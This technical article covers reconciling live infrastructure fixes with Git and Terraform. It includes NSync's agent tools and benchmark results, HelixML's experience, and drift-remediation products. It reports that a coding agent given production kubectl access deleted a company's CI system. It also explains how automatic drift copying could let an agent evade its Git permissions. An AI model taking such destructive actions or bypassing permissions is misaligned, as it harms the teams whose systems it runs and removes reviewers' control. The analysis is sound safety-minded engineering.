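The agent can't test its patch by applying it, because a mistake would change live infrastructure. Running `terraform plan` is safe but unhelpful, since the resulting plan is to undo the live change. NSync therefore gives the agent a `drift_report` tool, which lists only the resources that still differ and where the files define them. The agent edits the files and reruns the report as needed. Another tool, `self_critique`, lists every edit so far and prompts the agent to justify each one, which helps it notice edits unrelated to the drift.

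#### The store of past repairs

NSync keeps a text file of lessons for each project. One lesson is that Terraform turns off a certain kind of AWS rule with `is_enabled = false`, while the API uses `state = "DISABLED"`. The agent can look up lessons at the start of a repair and add new ones at the end, but only if the repair succeeds. It can also delete lessons that have stopped working.

### How well NSync did

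The tests used five public Terraform projects with 47 to 1,930 resources. Yang and colleagues took most of their drift scenarios from AWS's published operating procedures, such as turning on monitoring for a server. For each scenario, a language model wrote a changed version of the project's files. The researchers deployed the original version, then applied the changed version to the same infrastructure from a separate workspace. NSync received the original files and the API trace, and the changed version was the correct answer.

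A patch counted as correct if running `terraform plan` against the answer key's record of the infrastructure proposed nothing except importing resources that were new to Terraform. Choosing a different name for a resource did not count as an error.

Each system made three attempts at every scenario. Pass@k is the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts is correct. All the systems used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The baseline was an agent with a shell and file-editing tools but none of NSync's own tools.

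| System | Pass@1 | Pass@3 | Average tokens per repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.69 million |
| NSync without stored lessons | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.40 million |
| NSync with stored lessons | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.47 million |

Pass@1 is a better guide to production use than pass@3. Three attempts help only if someone can pick out the correct one, and a real repository has no reference solution to compare them against. On a single attempt, about one in five NSync patches was wrong.

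The two measures together also show whether failures repeat across attempts. If each NSync attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 99% of the time (1 − 0.2³). NSync's actual rate, 97%, is close to that, so many of its failures went away on another attempt. The same calculation for the baseline gives 87% (1 − 0.51³), but its actual rate was 71% because it kept failing on the same scenarios.

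The baseline's score is even weaker than it looks. In 127 of the 372 scenarios, the researchers made a change and then reversed it, so the right response was to leave the files alone. These cases usefully test whether a system ignores reversed changes, but a program that never edited anything should pass all of them and score 34%.

Yang and colleagues also tested NSync with parts removed, using one of the five projects. Without `drift_report`, pass@3 fell from 0.98 to 0.60, and without `self_critique` it fell to 0.81. Without steps 3 and 4, which work out the lasting changes in advance, it stayed at 0.98, but the average repair used 0.66 million tokens instead of 0.51 million. The stored lessons raised pass@1 from 0.70 to 0.84 on one project but lowered it from 0.70 to 0.65 on another.

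Most of NSync's remaining failures involved importing existing resources into Terraform. In one, the agent put the two halves of an identifier in the wrong order and never found the right format. The baseline, whose context filled with long plan outputs, sometimes made the worse mistake of concluding that applying the old files would fix the drift. For "api", that would mean restoring the 512Mi limit.

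Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in early 2025, so current models would probably score higher, and the gap between NSync and a plain agent may have changed.

### What injected drift can't show

In these tests, every change that was still live at the end belonged in the files. The `drift_report` tool is built on the same assumption, and Yang and colleagues leave distinguishing wanted from unwanted drift to future work. The 97% therefore measures how well NSync copies changes, but not whether it can decide which ones to copy.

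The scenarios were also tidier than real incidents. A language model wrote each change as Terraform code and Terraform applied it, so the answer could always be written in Terraform. The trace of an engineer trying fixes during an incident would probably be messier, and might include other people's work. The researchers left out changes they couldn't reverse or import, such as enlarging a disk volume, which is a common emergency fix.

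The definition of a correct patch covers the resulting infrastructure but not where the agent made the edit. A patch that hardcoded a value in a template would pass if the plan was clean, even if it caused problems in other environments.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, also object that NSync updates the files only after they have diverged from the cloud. They are developing CloudWeaver, which checks operations for conflicts before they reach the cloud provider. The criticism is fair, because a Terraform run between the live fix and the merge can undo the fix. But a team that has made an emergency change still has to get it into Git.

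### A fix that started in Git

A team doesn't need to copy a fix back into Git if the agent proposes it there first. HelixML's *An AI Agent Deleted Our CI System* (2026) describes the company's own experience of letting an agent make changes live, and then of having one propose them in Git. HelixML sells Helix Org, the agent product it used the second time.

While waiting for a flight to take off from Heathrow, the author gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, kubectl access to the production cluster. By the time the plane reached 10,000 feet, the agent had deleted the company's CI system, which builds and tests its code. The author spent half the flight rebuilding it while colleagues sent passwords and keys over WhatsApp. The author blames a bad judgement call and permissions that let the agent act on it, but doesn't say what the task was or which command deleted the system.

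The company then set up an agent that could propose changes in Git but couldn't run commands on the cluster. At 4am one day, an alert warned that the CI system's 8Gi storage volume had 8.5% of its space left and would fill within four days. The agent found the setting in the repository, read the storage software's documentation to check that the volume could grow while in use, and opened a pull request that changed one line from 8Gi to 20Gi. It warned that some Helm charts don't allow this kind of change and included a kubectl command as a fallback. A person merged the pull request and Flux applied it. The volume went from 91.5% full to 37% without a restart.

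This is one success on an easy task, reported by the seller, and it is hard to compare with the deletion because the task and the permissions were both different. Still, merging the change into Git first meant there was no live fix to copy back. Even if the engineer had then needed the fallback command, the new live value would have matched Git.

HelixML concedes that this works less well for unfamiliar faults, where someone has to read logs and inspect Pods. Read-only cluster access would help with that.

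### Whether copying back approves unauthorised changes

Several products now write a pull request automatically when they find drift. env0 uses AI to rewrite the affected Terraform code. Firefly's *Remediating drifts* describes a similar option to update the code and another to restore the cloud resource.

The main objection to such tools is that they can turn an unauthorised change into approved configuration. Suppose an agent opens a database port to the internet while troubleshooting and leaves it open. While the firewall rule exists only in the live system, a drift check can report it, and the controller or the next Terraform run can remove it. Once a tool copies the rule into Git, drift checks no longer report it. If a security engineer then closes the port by hand, the controller may open it again.

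Automatic copying could also give an agent a way around its permissions. An agent that can change the cluster but can't push to Git could make a direct change, and the copying tool would commit it. This could happen even if the agent didn't intend it.

The danger is greatest when nobody reviews the result. env0 lets customers apply these pull requests automatically, according to a policy. Under its "Smart Remediation" setting, a change in the cloud produces a pull request to update the code, and an unapplied change in the code triggers a deployment. The setting relies on where a change started, which is a poor guide to whether anyone wanted it.

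Review offers some protection, but merging this kind of pull request often changes nothing in the running system because the value is already live. A busy reviewer could easily treat it as bookkeeping and approve a firewall rule they would have questioned if it had been proposed before it went live.

Without the pull request, however, the port might stay open for months, unreviewed. The pull request at least shows a reviewer the exact rule to approve or reject. The objection is therefore a strong argument against merging copied changes automatically, but a much weaker one against generating the pull requests.

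Git-Ape's *Drift* describes an agent workflow for Azure that makes the decision more explicit. For each deployment with significant drift, the agent opens two draft pull requests, one to restore the cloud and one to update the files. A person merges one or closes both. The agent opens both even for critical drift such as a removed firewall, where restoring should be the default. It reports drift only after at least two consecutive checks, which run daily by default, so a dangerous rule could stay open for a day or more before anyone sees a pull request. Git-Ape's *Configuration Drift Detection Guide* warns that the feature is experimental and unsuitable as a compliance control in production.

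It makes sense to restore firewall rules, permissions and encryption settings first and discuss the change afterwards. HashiCorp's *Use health assessments to detect infrastructure drift* likewise tells readers to revert a manual change to a security group.

Automatic merging is easier to justify for changes that start in Git. HelixML's author plans to allow it for volume-size changes after seeing the agent handle 50 correctly. That rule covers one field, and no change goes live before it is merged. A fix copied from the live system has already skipped review, so if it were merged automatically, nobody would ever review it.

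### What a reviewer needs to know

#### Who made the change

A generated commit may not identify the account that made the live change, even though the audit log can. By default, GitOps Reverser gives every commit the same configured author. If an operator connects it to the Kubernetes audit log, it lists the account that made the change as the author, or marks the author as unknown when it can't find one. ConfigButler notes that managed Kubernetes services generally don't offer this connection, so reviewers using those services have to look up the account separately.

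#### Why they made it

A diff that changes memory from 512Mi to 2Gi doesn't show why the value was changed. A language model asked to describe the change could easily write "increase memory to improve stability", which sounds like a reason but is only a guess from the numbers. The pull request should link to the incident ticket or the agent's transcript and include the measurements behind the new value. In a good example from HelixML, an agent proposes raising a CPU limit from 500m to 800m (1000m is one processor core) because use had peaked at about 450m over the past week.

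The reviewer shouldn't adopt a change that nobody can explain. According to Scalr's *Drift Remediation Strategies for Terraform*, such drift is itself a sign that something unexpected happened.

GitLab asks whoever made the change to write the merge request, which works because that person knows the reason for the change. An agent may not remember the reason in a later session, so it should open the merge request before closing the incident. Someone else should approve the merge request.

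#### Whether it still holds

An emergency fix can become unnecessary within hours. Scalr gives the example of extra capacity added in an emergency, which a team should keep only if it still needs it. The reviewer should also compare the pull request with the live system again just before merging. If another agent has since raised the memory limit from 2Gi to 3Gi, merging the older pull request would lower the limit on a running service.

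### The commit that makes the fix last

In the earlier example, Argo CD has self-heal off and the agent patches "api" at 03:04 on Monday. This time, the agent also opens a pull request before it closes the incident, and an engineer reviews it at 09:00. The audit log confirms that the agent's account sent the patch. There have been no out-of-memory kills since. Monitoring shows that each container's memory use has levelled off at around 900Mi, which suggests the cause was traffic rather than a leak, though six hours is too short to be sure.

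The engineer also adds a memory request of 1Gi, which cuts the total reserved for the three replicas from 6Gi to 3Gi. The final change is:

```diff
       - name: api
         resources:
+          requests:
+            memory: 1Gi
           limits:
-            memory: 512Mi
+            memory: 2Gi
```

The commit message records what the diff can't show:

```
Raise the memory limit of "api" to 2Gi

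Containers ran out of memory at 512Mi after traffic grew.
incident-agent set 2Gi directly on 5 October 2026 at 03:04.
No kills since then. Memory use has levelled off near 900Mi.
Add a 1Gi request so that Pods don't reserve the full limit.
Check for a slow leak on 12 October.
```

After the merge, Argo CD fetches the commit within about three minutes and applies it. The limit is already 2Gi, so that line doesn't affect the running Pods. The new request does change the Pod template, so Kubernetes replaces the Pods once. Argo CD then marks the application as Synced. When a developer changes the log level on Thursday, Argo CD applies the files again and the new Pods start with 2Gi.
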